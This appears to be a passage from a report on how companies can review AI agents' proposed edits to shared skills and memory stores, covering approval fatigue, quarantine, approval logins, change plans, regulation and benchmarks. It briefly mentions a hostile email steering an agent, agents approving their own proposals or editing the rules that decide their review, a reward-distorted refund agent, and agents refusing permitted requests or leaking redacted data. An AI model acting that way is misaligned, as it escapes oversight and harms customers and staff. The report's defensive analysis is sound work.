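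Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval requests altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains.

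*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a study of how agents request approval, found that most requests in products show only a raw command on a single line. Comparisons of old and new text give the reviewer much more information, but products mainly use them for file edits. Skill edits are usually file edits, so a full comparison should be easy to provide, although OpenClaw's approval prompt in September gave only a description and some measurements.

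Knowing about the risks does not seem to make people more careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent did so, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

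Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably careful about approving agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved some actions without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who compared old and new code line by line were more careful about four of the seven kinds of action, including access to secrets and destructive commands. The developers reported their own behaviour, and the sample does not represent all developers, but the results give companies little reason to assume that a good code reviewer will also read skill edits well.

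A long record of approvals is weak evidence that an agent's proposals are good. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Some of those users may have learned when the agent is reliable, and others may have tired of answering its requests. Before a company stops asking a refund manager to approve an agent's edits, it needs to know whether she read the last hundred she approved.

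### When proposals grow faster than the number of reviewers

The experiments so far concern individual reviewers, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a whole software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before it takes effect. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year.

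By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

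The percentages don't show how much the total number of pull requests had grown, so the next table converts them into rough counts for every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

| Human review | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read a good change carefully and have nothing to add, so these approvals alone do not prove neglect. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the time for careful review hardly grew.

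The median size of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to get from the first human review to approval and merging, though they did not go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers had a growing backlog.

Quality did not obviously fall as human review declined. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence that not every change needs human review, at least at a company with good tests and automatic reviewers. But He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and code that has become harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets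 for AI tools.

A skill library could become overloaded with proposed edits faster than a codebase, because agents can propose them after any conversation, at any hour. Reversed edits would also be a less reliable sign of trouble there, because people often notice when a program breaks, while a refund skill that had lost its receipt check would still seem to work.

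## How should a review and curation workflow be built?

A good review process sends people the changes that need their judgement and lets software handle the rest. Researchers have tested several parts of this process separately, but apparently nobody has tested the whole process on a skill library in daily use. The table lists the parts in roughly the order they apply to a proposed change.

| Step | What happens | What supports it |
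|---|---|---|
| Hold | The draft waits where agents cannot load it | Good practice |
| Describe | Software attaches the difference, evidence and history | Weak evidence: a better display widened what people checked, but nobody showed that it improved the skills |
| Test | The old and new versions attempt the same cases | Good evidence where a program can judge the result |
| Sort | Fixed rules determine who decides | Evidence that sorting saves time, but none for the criteria suggested here |
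| Batch | Related proposals reach the reviewer together, a few at a time | Indirect evidence from studies of approval fatigue |
| Approve | The owner decides under her own login | Good practice |
| Release | The new version handles a few cases first | Good practice |
| Sample | People read some of the admitted changes later | Statistical reasoning |
| Record refusals | Rejected drafts stay on file with a reason | Good practice |
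| Undo | Software restores the old version and finds what the new one affected | One small experiment on recording sources |
| Retire | Old items leave the active store | Evidence that deletion helps only if the judge is accurate |

### Keeping drafts out of use

Ding and colleagues recommend that every new entry start in quarantine, a part of the store that agents don't use. An entry moves to the live store only after a check that its authority is current and its source can be trusted. Of the 435 works they coded, 87 touch on this kind of validation, and most of those only filter entries when an agent searches for them.

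The same protection should cover edits in progress. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, describe altk-evolve, IBM software that sits between agents and their stores. They argue that a failed merge must not leave half-merged advice where agents can find it, and that a draft awaiting approval must not influence what agents do. They list rules for approval and rollback as future work.

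In altk-evolve, agents have no tool for merging memories or inspecting the store as a whole. Jayaram and colleagues want curation to be "a governed, human-visible act". But agents do have tools for creating an entry and publishing it to others. A company that wanted to approve every shared rule would have to remove the publishing tool or add an approval step to it.

Edits by people need basic checks too. Ding and colleagues describe a system in which users can see, change and delete an agent's memories directly. Since the system has no rules about which edits are valid, a user can introduce a contradiction without any warning.

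### What a proposal should contain

According to Ding and colleagues, most memory systems explicitly store only an entry's content. They propose adding seven fields: who authorised the entry, where it applies, whether it can change, where it came from, which decisions it influenced, what kind of entry it is, and its time. Jayaram and colleagues also record an owner, a reason, and the number of later successes and failures.

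A reviewer needs much of the same information before an entry takes effect. For the receipt proposal, it could look like this:

| Part | Receipt proposal | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference | Removes the receipt check for orders under €50 | Whether the description, scripts or permissions changed as well |
| Evidence | Links to the records of forty refunds | Whether these cases could have revealed a problem |
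| Scope | Every refund agent, in every shop | Whether the evidence covers all of them |
| Test results | Both versions on the same claims, some with false receipts | What the change improves and what it breaks |
| Provenance | The agent, its model, the date and the skill version | Whether the forty cases count as independent support |
| Owner | The refund manager for the skill, the head of finance for the rule | Who has to agree |
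| Expiry date | Six months after admission | When someone must look at it again |

Ordinary software should supply the difference between the old and new versions, the test results and the provenance, because an agent may leave something out of its own summary. The agent can still explain why it proposed the change, but that explanation should appear separately from the facts the software collected.

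The expiry date needs a rule for what happens when it arrives. A temporary exception, such as accepting late returns during a postal strike, should end on that date. A permanent safeguard should stay in force while its owner decides whether to renew it. Otherwise the receipt check could lapse because its owner was on holiday, which would have the same effect as accepting the agent's proposal.

### A standard message for approval

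*memorywire* defines a message that any memory system could send to get approval. The message contains the operation, the agent's identifier, the original request and a structured comparison with the current store, and it can also include the agent's reasoning. The reply contains the decision, the reviewer's identity and the time, and can include a reason.

Until a reviewer decides on a new entry, the database marks it as pending and searches skip it. The reviewer can approve it, reject it, merge it with an existing entry, or delete an older entry that it replaces.

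The workflow can cover adding, deleting and merging entries, but not searches or the expiry of old entries. It is off unless the requesting program or a company rule turns it on. The company should set the rule itself, because an agent that controls this setting could skip the review.

*memorywire* stores a procedure as a set of states and the transitions allowed between them, so it would not directly handle a folder of Markdown files and scripts. The company could use the same message for its refund skill, but it would need version control or a similar tool to compare and replace the files.

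The published tests mostly check whether the software works. The largest set ran 16 scenarios on each of five storage systems. Of the 80 combinations, 68 passed, none failed, and 12 were skipped because of known limitations. In a search test with 100 stored facts, the software found every relevant entry for 42 questions, but it also returned entries for all eight questions that had no answer in the store.

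The skipped scenarios reveal two practical problems. One of the storage systems, Cognee, doesn't give the software a usable identifier for each entry, so a manager could approve a deletion that has no effect. Three of the five systems treat an expiry request with no conditions as matching every entry. Since expiry doesn't go through approval, one badly formed request could affect an agent's whole store.

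No reviewers took part in these tests. *memorywire* lists a study with 10 to 20 operators as future work, so it is still unknown whether this message helps people make better decisions.

### An approval from a known person

Approval of a change must come from a person, not from the agent that proposed it. If a hostile email has misled an agent into proposing a rule, the agent will probably also approve it. Separate approval helps only if the agent cannot pose as the reviewer, so the system must be able to confirm the reviewer's identity.

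The review page in *memorywire* falls short of this because all reviewers share one access token, which works like a password. The log records a name, but the token does not show who actually made the decision. An agent that obtained the token could also approve its own proposals. If the company never sets a token, the page has no login. Individual logins and limits on which agents each person may review are planned.

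The refund company should therefore use its normal staff accounts for approvals and keep those credentials away from its agents. It should also check that each approver has authority over the rule being changed. If a change affects who receives money, someone other than the person who asked the agent for it should approve it.

An approval should apply to one exact version, so if the agent later rewrites a sentence, the new text needs its own decision. The log should also be stored where agents cannot alter it. *memorywire*'s code only adds lines to its log, but anyone with write access to the database file can change or delete them.

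*memorywire* also offers an optional feature that learns from the reviewer. After a set number of consistent decisions, it automatically allows similar changes and logs each one. This could save a careful reviewer time, but if a tired reviewer approves changes out of habit, the feature would start approving similar ones automatically.

### Which changes should wait for approval?

Three properties of a change can determine how the company handles it. Reach is the number of people and agents it can affect. Reversibility is how completely the company could undo its effects, including those outside the store. Authority is whether the change stays within an existing decision or requires a new one.

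| Route | Reach | Reversibility | Authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit automatically and log | One person or agent | Restoring the file is enough | Changes no rule or permission | A corrected link in private notes |
| Admit on trial and sample later | One team or a limited set of cases | Errors appear soon and are cheap to correct | Applies an existing rule in a new way | A better method for reading faded receipts |
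| Require the owner's approval | The whole company or its customers | Money, private data or messages may leave the company | Changes a rule, permission or safeguard | No receipt check for orders under €50 |

The strictest column should apply. The receipt proposal would need approval even if the company tried it in only one shop, because it removes a safeguard that finance added. If the software can't determine which row applies, the change should also go to the owner.

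The agent that proposes a change should not choose which row applies to it. Ordinary code can do that by checking which file changed, who uses it and which tools it can call. The company can also mark lines that nobody may remove without approval, such as the receipt check. People must approve changes to these markings, the sorting rules and the tests, because an agent that could edit them could choose how its own changes are reviewed.

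Sharing a private note or skill should count as a new proposal, because its reach grows even though the text stays the same. Sharing also raises the question of who owns a skill that several teams use.

Sorting could give the refund manager more time for the edits that matter. If only four of her forty daily edits needed approval, she could spend 15 minutes on each of those and three minutes on each of four sampled edits, which would take 72 minutes instead of two hours. These numbers are invented, and a company with many risky edits would save less time.

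Batching can help if the batches are small. The manager should see proposals for the same skill together, because one may contradict another or make it unnecessary. But she should decide on each one separately unless they depend on each other. A button that approves thirty edits at once would undo most of the benefit of sorting. Urgent corrections, such as fixing a wrong bank account number, should not wait for the next batch.

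### Trials and later checks

When a skill is revised, the agent can first use the new version to prepare decisions without acting on them, while the old version still handles the customer. The company then compares the results. If they look sound, the new version can handle a small share of real cases, then a larger one. The company should decide beforehand what will end the trial, such as a single payment made without proof of purchase.

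A short trial can miss a fairly common fault. Suppose the company handles 400 small refunds a week and uses a new version for 5 per cent of them, or 20. If a fault affects one refund in fifty, it has a 33 per cent chance of appearing at least once in the first week. Over four weeks the chance rises to 80 per cent, but someone still has to recognise the fault when it appears.

Trials also miss problems that appear only after people learn about the change. The receipt proposal could look safe for four weeks and become expensive once customers heard about it.

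Changes that take effect without approval need later checks. If a share f of them is bad and a person reads n chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one bad change is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of changes are bad, a sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance. If the reviewer recognises only half of the bad changes she reads, her chance of catching at least one in the sample of 59 drops to 78 per cent. The company could estimate how many she misses by occasionally adding a known bad proposal to her queue, much as Anthropic's research vendor tested people with dangerous commands. It would need to keep these test proposals out of the live store.

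The workflow should also keep a record of each rejected proposal, including its text, the evidence, the reviewer's reason and the version of the skill at the time. If another agent proposes the same change, it can then receive the earlier answer, and the manager has to review the proposal again only if the evidence has changed. *memorywire* can hide a rejected entry or delete it permanently, depending on its settings. Hiding it is better here, provided that agents can't find the rejected text and mistake it for a rule.

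### Undoing and retiring changes

To roll back a bad edit, the company must restore the old file and then do the harder work of finding the refunds, notes and other skills that the bad version affected. Ding and colleagues argue that every action should link to the stored records that justified it. Without these links, the company would have to search all refunds since the edit. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey expose any way to roll back state.

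Some systems already collect part of the needed information. Jayaram and colleagues describe a log of which memories an agent consulted and whether it followed them. If the receipt check disappeared by mistake, reviewers could use such a log to check only the refunds in which an agent used the faulty version, instead of every refund.

Knowing where entries came from can help in removing bad ones. The companion benchmark to *memorywire*, PurgeBench, adds 30 harmful entries to a store and then tries to clean it. The score is

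RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

ER measures how much of the harmful material the procedure removes, UR how much useful material it keeps, and RR how well it prevents the harmful material from coming back. H is the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low, so deleting the whole store or doing nothing scores zero.

Removing entries from untrusted sources scored 0.64, the best of the seven procedures tested. Scanning the text for suspicious content, which often misses plain falsehoods, scored 0.036. The same researcher built the benchmark and the software, so the result needs an independent check. Removal by source would do little against an honest mistake by one of the company's own agents, because the company trusts that source. For such a mistake, the company needs the version history and the link to the original task.

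None of the automatic procedures could remove a harmful instruction from an otherwise useful entry without destroying the useful part. For example, an entry might say that receipts from the airport shop carry an old company name and that agents should therefore accept them without checking. Someone who knows the shop could keep the fact about the name and delete the instruction. The recovery tool in *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review, and it can show all planned removals before it makes any.

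Retiring entries can be dangerous for similar reasons. *memorywire* can select entries by age, type, low confidence or lack of recent use, then delete, archive or demote them. Applying these criteria could also remove the product recall procedure. Archiving should therefore be the default, and the owner should approve the retirement of anything the company needs only in an emergency.

### Changes authorised in advance

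A company can also approve a narrow class of changes once, along with the tests each change must pass. Regulators of medical software already use a version of this. In the United States, a medical device maker generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law allows the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance.

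The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that a plan for a device that uses AI should describe the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The method must include the results that a new version has to achieve. The agency reviews the plan together with the device.

Once the plan is authorized, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new application. It might retrain the software on new data of the same kind, or make it work with images from another brand of scanner. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says updates must be implemented "exactly as specified". If a change isn't in the plan, or the maker doesn't follow the agreed method, the maker will probably need to submit a new application. Departing from the plan can also make the device illegal to sell.

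The FDA recommends that the plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and these must keep the device within its intended use. The plan may let software update itself without a person deciding each time, but the maker should set clear limits for such updates. Changes to the plan itself generally need another review.

One rule for permitting devices prevents a chain of small changes from becoming the new standard unnoticed. Some devices receive permission because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. If the earlier device had a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any changes under that plan. A later version can serve as the standard only after it has itself been reviewed. The refund company could likewise compare each new skill with the last version that a person approved, as well as with the latest automatic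 one.

The August 2025 edition of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* replaced the earlier one and recommends the same three-part plan. The guidance is not binding and covers only medical devices. It also mainly concerns trained models, whose makers can often measure accuracy on separate test data. A written business rule may have no comparable measure.

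The EU AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk systems, which include many systems used in hiring. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Unlike the FDA's procedure, the assessment doesn't always involve an outside reviewer, because providers can assess many high-risk systems themselves.

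Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that learn from their own effects to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to address any such feedback loops. The simulated agent that learned to give refunds because customers rated them highly is an example of a feedback loop distorting an agent's decisions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its outputs and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every change to what the system has learned. For certain biometric identification systems, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but that rule applies to the system's outputs.

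The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These duties probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary shop's refund agent.

The company could still write its own change plan. For example, the refund manager could let agents add new receipt layouts if the revised skill reads at least 98 of 100 test receipts correctly, accepts none of the forged ones and leaves every refund rule unchanged. An agent could then add a new layout the same day. The plan would not cover removing the receipt check, however well the skill performed.

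### The receipt proposal from draft to decision

Suppose the invented company runs the receipt proposal through this workflow. The draft goes into quarantine, and agents keep checking receipts. Software compares the files, attaches the records of the forty refunds and marks the edit for approval because it removes a safeguard from a skill that pays out money.

The test uses 300 small claims that staff have already checked. Of these, 270 are valid and 30 have missing or forged receipts.

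| Version | Valid claims paid | Invalid claims refused |
|---|---|---|
| Current skill | 265 of 270 | 28 of 30 |
| Proposed skill | 270 of 270 | 0 of 30 |

Under the proposal, the company would pay five customers whose valid claims the current skill refuses, but it would also pay 28 more invalid claims. The test deliberately contains more invalid claims than the company normally receives, so it doesn't show what the change would cost in daily work. If an average claim is €30 and skipping the check saves €0.50, the company would lose money once more than about 1.8 per cent of claims were invalid. The original forty refunds don't rule out an invalid-claim rate as high as 7 per cent.

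The refund manager reads the difference and notices that all forty refunds were made while the check was in force. She then opens the five valid claims that agents refused under the current skill. In each case, the receipt was too faded to read, but the payment system had a record of the purchase. She suggests a narrower edit that would let agents use the payment record when they can't read a receipt, and asks the head of finance about both versions.

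He knows that the auditors require proof of purchase for every refund and that they accept payment records. He rejects the original proposal and agrees to the narrower rule for orders under €50. The test could not have revealed the auditors' requirement, and the manager had no authority to waive it.

The agent drafts the new version, and the software tests it on the same claims and 50 new ones. The new version pays four of the five customers with faded receipts and accepts no additional invalid claims. The manager and the head of finance approve that exact text under their own logins, with a renewal date in six months. Agents use it for 5 per cent of small refunds during the first four weeks, and the manager reads a random sample of those decisions before extending it to all small refunds.

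The company keeps the original proposal on file with the reason for its rejection, and adds a test that fails any refund without proof of purchase. A month later, another agent finishes a run of uneventful refunds and again proposes dropping the check. The edit fails the new test, and the agent receives the head of finance's earlier answer, so no one has to write it again.

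## How does oversight affect what an organisation remembers?

Before the head of finance answered the receipt proposal, the reason for the receipt check existed only in his memory and perhaps in an old email. Now it is on file, where a new manager or another agent can find it after he retires, so the review added to what the company knows. Review can also keep knowledge out of use, for example when a correction waits in a queue for weeks and everyone keeps working from the old rule.

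In *Organizational Memory* (1991), the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson described organisational memory as stored information from an organisation's past that can affect its present decisions. *Understanding Organizational Memory*, a later overview, credits them with the first framework to bring the subject together. Walsh and Ungson listed five places inside an organisation that hold knowledge, plus archives outside it. The examples in this table come from the invented refund company.

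| Place | What it could hold | How the company could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | The head of finance knows what the auditors want | He leaves |
| Culture | Staff take it for granted that a refund needs a receipt | Agents take over refunds, and the habit fades |
| Transformations (procedures that turn inputs into results) | The refund skill | An agent rewrites it |
| Structures (roles) | Finance has to agree to new refund rules | A reorganisation gives refunds to the sales team |
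| Ecology (the physical workplace) | The refund desk is next to the finance office | The desk moves |
| External archives | The auditors' own files | The company changes auditors |

Shared understandings can survive after the people who formed them leave, according to the summary of Walsh and Ungson's work in Helpjuice's *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*. *Understanding Organizational Memory* cites a 1990 study by Argote, Beckman and Epple, which suggested that using organisational memory well can reduce the harm of losing staff. But Walsh and Ungson warned that memory can make an organisation rigid, because people repeat a stored response when the situation calls for a new one. The refund company, for example, might keep demanding paper receipts for years after its auditors began accepting payment records.

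If the company automates its refunds and keeps only the skill, it may still know how to pay a refund long after everyone who knew the reasons behind the process has left.

### Rules small enough to approve

An organisation can keep the reasons for its rules by storing them with each rule. Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* for companies where many agents share the same policies. The researchers work at SAP Signavio, which makes business process management software.

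The main example is an invoice that doesn't match the order. A process diagram shows that someone must clarify the mismatch. A written procedure allows differences below €250 for preferred suppliers, but a separate policy requires anything involving medical equipment to go to the compliance team, whatever the amount. A fourth document explains who is responsible at one subsidiary. An agent that finds only one of these documents may make the wrong decision.

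Kirchdorfer and colleagues therefore break documents into "process atoms", each of which holds exactly one rule, constraint or responsibility. The refund company's rule could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Require proof of purchase for refunds |
| Source | Finance handbook, section 4 |
| Applicability | All refunds in all shops |
| Action | Check the receipt; for orders under €50, use the payment record if the receipt is unreadable |
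| Purpose | The auditors require proof of purchase for every refund |
| Tags | Refunds, finance |

Software extracts candidate atoms from the documents. A component called the Global Curator checks that each candidate has a clear scope and contains a single rule, then compares it with the existing atoms to find duplicates and conflicts. The Curator then proposes a group of additions, changes and removals. A human expert checks these proposals against their sources and can accept, edit or reject each one. Different departments own different rules, so finance would decide on rules about payments and procurement on rules about matching invoices.

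When an agent starts a task, it sends a description of the situation to a search component, which filters the atoms by tag and then selects the relevant ones by meaning. The tags matter because two subsidiaries may have different versions of an invoice rule, and the text of each version may not specify which subsidiary it is for. The agent receives the selected atoms as context, which informs its decision but doesn't formally constrain it.

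The size of an atom is a compromise. A reviewer can't approve or update one rule separately if it is part of a long document, but Kirchdorfer and colleagues argue that splitting rules further would lose the business meaning experts need to judge them.

They tested the design with an agent that handled employees' purchase requests. They wrote nine documents for a fictional company. Five of these contained a total of 11 purchasing rules, and the other four dealt with unrelated matters. The agent received each of ten requests four times, and had to either create a correct order or refuse.

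| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| Search of document passages | 70% | 80% |
| Search of process atoms | 88% | 95% |

The passage search failed to find rules that applied to every purchase. For example, an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, the unit that would pay. A finance policy required every order to name one, but the search missed it because its wording had little in common with a request for notebooks.

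The atoms led the passages by six or seven runs out of 40, and the 40 runs covered only ten different requests. The passage search also returned just five passages of about 600 characters. The researchers didn't test an agent with access to all nine documents, reasoning that a large company could never supply everything at once. That is a fair point, but the comparison would have shown whether the atoms helped beyond giving the agent the right text.

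The experiment also didn't test human approval. Software extracted the atoms, and Kirchdorfer and colleagues report no human review of them. They make a reasonable but untested argument that people must govern a shared memory because it affects agents across many departments. Most of the remaining errors do suggest that a reviewer could help. In some runs, the agent refused a permitted purchase because software had given one rule too broad a scope. Someone who compared that atom with its source might have noticed the mistake.

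### Keeping the decisions that no longer apply

When the company changes a rule, it has to decide what to do with the old one. An agent usually needs the current rule, but an auditor who asks about a refund from April needs the rule in force then.

Some memory systems overwrite old facts, which makes that question impossible to answer. *TOKI* (2026) reports a test in which a program entered Bob as Alice's manager in the memory system Mem0, then entered Carol. The program searched the entry's history and found no record that named Bob as the replaced value.

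*Mem++* (Yehia, Abdelkareem and colleagues, 2026) explains why overwriting older information with newer suits a conversation better than an organisation. If one person says she has moved house, her newer address is probably right. In a company, many people write independently, and the newest document may be only a proposal that contradicts an approved decision. A system that overwrites can replace the decision with the proposal and leave no record that they conflicted.

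Reasons are lost in a similar way, because many systems store a document only as short facts. For example, a system might reduce a memo about refunds to "returns deadline: 14 days" and leave out the condition attached to the deadline, the explanation for it and the name of the person who agreed to it.

Mem++ keeps every document whole, with its date and, if known, its author. No language model rewrites anything at that stage. When a question concerns a particular date θ, the system searches only

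S(θ) = {documents r in the active store with date t(r) ≤ θ}

If the company set a returns policy in March, revised it in June and reversed it in September, a question about 1 May would bring up only the March document. Mem++ then ranks the eligible documents by shared words, author labels and similarity of meaning, and combines the rankings:

score(r) = Σ w / (60 + rank of r)

The sum covers the rankings in which the document appears, and w is the weight of each ranking. The answering model receives the best matches with their dates and decides between the versions itself.

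Yehia and colleagues tested this on OrgMemBench, a benchmark by Jack Gardner that imitates the records of one fictional organisation. The version they used has 73 questions and 443 documents from 18 months. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers, and the scores below are out of 100. Mem0 can overwrite facts, Zep's graph keeps old facts with dates, and the passage search keeps the original text in pieces.

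| What the question concerns | Questions | Mem0 | Zep | Passage search | Mem++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that later ones replaced | 15 | 40.8 | 31.4 | 66.1 | 67.7 |
| Where a decision came from | 15 | 55.0 | 42.5 | 79.7 | 65.9 |
| When a rule held and when someone recorded it | 7 | 50.0 | 23.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| What the record showed on a given date | 15 | 25.1 | 76.8 | 40.9 | 83.0 |
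| The chain of reasons for a decision | 15 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| Contradictions | 6 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 75.4 | 47.2 |
| All | 73 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.6 |

The two methods that kept the original text did much better overall than Mem0 and Zep. Overwriting can't fully explain the gap, because Zep keeps its old facts and still did poorly. Reducing documents to facts probably also hurt performance a good deal.

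Mem++'s lead over the simple passage search comes from the 15 questions about a given date, the only ones where it can use its date filter. On the other 58 questions, the passage search scores higher, averaging 58.6 against 51.0 for Mem++. A company that already has searchable documents might therefore gain most of the benefit by adding reliable dates and a date filter.

Keeping the documents was not enough to answer questions about contradictions or chains of reasons reliably. Mem++ scored below both Mem0 and the passage search on contradictions, though six questions are too few to rank the methods. Every method scored below 23 on chains of reasons. The reasons were in the documents, but the models seldom found or connected enough of them. With a stronger answering model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mem++'s overall score was almost unchanged at 57.0.

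*MoM* (2026) provides further evidence from long conversations. On 75 questions about information that had since changed, a system that keeps linked versions scored 62.7 per cent and Mem0 scored 37.3. But Mem0 did better on questions that required combining several facts, scoring 35.9 per cent compared with 29.3 for the system that keeps versions.

Records of approval could give an agent information that dates can't. If a store records that the head of finance agreed to an older document and that a newer one is only a sales manager's suggestion, the agent has grounds for following the older one. OrgMemBench can't show how much this would help, because the documents in the tested version have no separate author field.

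### One store, several kinds of reader

A shared store also needs rules about who may read what, because approving a note as accurate doesn't settle who should see it. Suppose a clerk records that a customer returned a coat late because she was in hospital. The refund manager may need this note to approve an exception, but staff in the other shops don't.

*GATEMEM* (2026) tests agents that serve several people with different rights. Its 91 invented histories come from medical, office, educational and household settings, and people in them add facts, change permissions and ask the agent to forget things. At 2,218 points, someone asks a question. The benchmark measures how often the agent gives a full answer to a person entitled to one (U), how often it breaks an access rule (A), and how often it fails to honour a deletion (F). The combined score is

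U × (1 − A) × (1 − F)

so an agent can't earn a high score by answering everyone or by refusing everyone. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Setting | What the agent could use | Useful answers | Access failures | Deletion failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Whole history | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Medical | Search | 64.8% | 25.0% | 7.9% |
| Medical | Search with access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
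| Office | Whole history | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Office | Search | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Office | Search with access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |

In the office, adding access rules to the search reduced access failures by about ten points without making the agent less useful. In the medical setting, it cut them by more than half but also removed many legitimate answers. For example, the agent refused a pharmacist who was entitled to see a patient's current medication. Even the agent with the whole history, which had the best result, failed one access test in ten, a rate that would worry a hospital.

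Agents can reveal a secret while appearing to protect it. When a patient's relative asked whether a record concerned dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection, one system labelled its reply as redacted but named the type of record. Having a reviewer approve every entry in the store could not have prevented this, because the mistake occurred in the answer.

Deletion also conflicts with keeping history. Mem++ never deletes a document, which helps the auditor who asks about April, but a customer may ask the company to forget her hospital stay. The company would then have to remove the personal detail and keep the decision, which is much easier if they are stored in separate entries. *GATEMEM* checks only whether an agent reveals deleted information, so a system could pass while still keeping a copy in its database.

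### Publishing first or reviewing first

People who maintain shared knowledge disagreed about when to review it long before AI agents wrote any of it. Nupedia, an online encyclopedia that started in 2000, asked experts for articles and put each one through several stages of review before publication. It had finished only about two dozen when it closed in 2003. Wikipedia began in January 2001 as a side project of Nupedia. It let anyone publish immediately and let others correct the text afterwards, and within a year it had roughly 20,000 articles.

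It is unclear how much review contributed to Nupedia's failure, because there is only one example of each approach and the two projects differed in many other ways. Nupedia wanted experts, while Wikipedia accepted anyone. Wikipedia's software made a one-word correction easy, and Wikipedia's success drew people away from Nupedia. The number of articles also doesn't measure their accuracy.

Later changes at Wikipedia allow a better comparison. Some language editions introduced FlaggedRevs, a system that holds back edits by new and unregistered users until a trusted volunteer has checked them. Readers see the last approved version in the meantime. Edits by trusted users still appear at once. On German Wikipedia, an editor becomes trusted automatically after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments.

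*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 editions in the year before and the year after each introduced the system. The table gives the immediate change in standard deviations, a measure of how much an edition's monthly figure normally varies. The study counted an edit as rejected if someone later reversed it.

| Outcome | Editors without accounts | First-time registered editors | All editors |
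|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Number of edits | −0.63 | about 0 | −0.32 |

The first row clearly shows that review kept a great many bad edits away from readers, although the measure doesn't count bad edits that a reviewer approved and nobody reversed. The other rows give little evidence that people wrote better edits because they expected a check.

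Editors without accounts contributed less after the change. Tran and colleagues write that this drop doesn't pass their stricter statistical test, but their reported p-value of 0.003 does pass, since it is below the test's limit of 0.00625. They found no clear drop in contributions from first-time registered editors or in the total number of edits. Newcomers were slightly less likely to return. Among newcomers with an account whose first edit never became public, the model's estimated return rate was 67 per cent before the change and about 2 per cent lower after it.

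These results are evidence against the fear that review before publication inevitably ruins a shared project. They don't rule out moderate harm, because the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It also had no comparison group of editions without the system.

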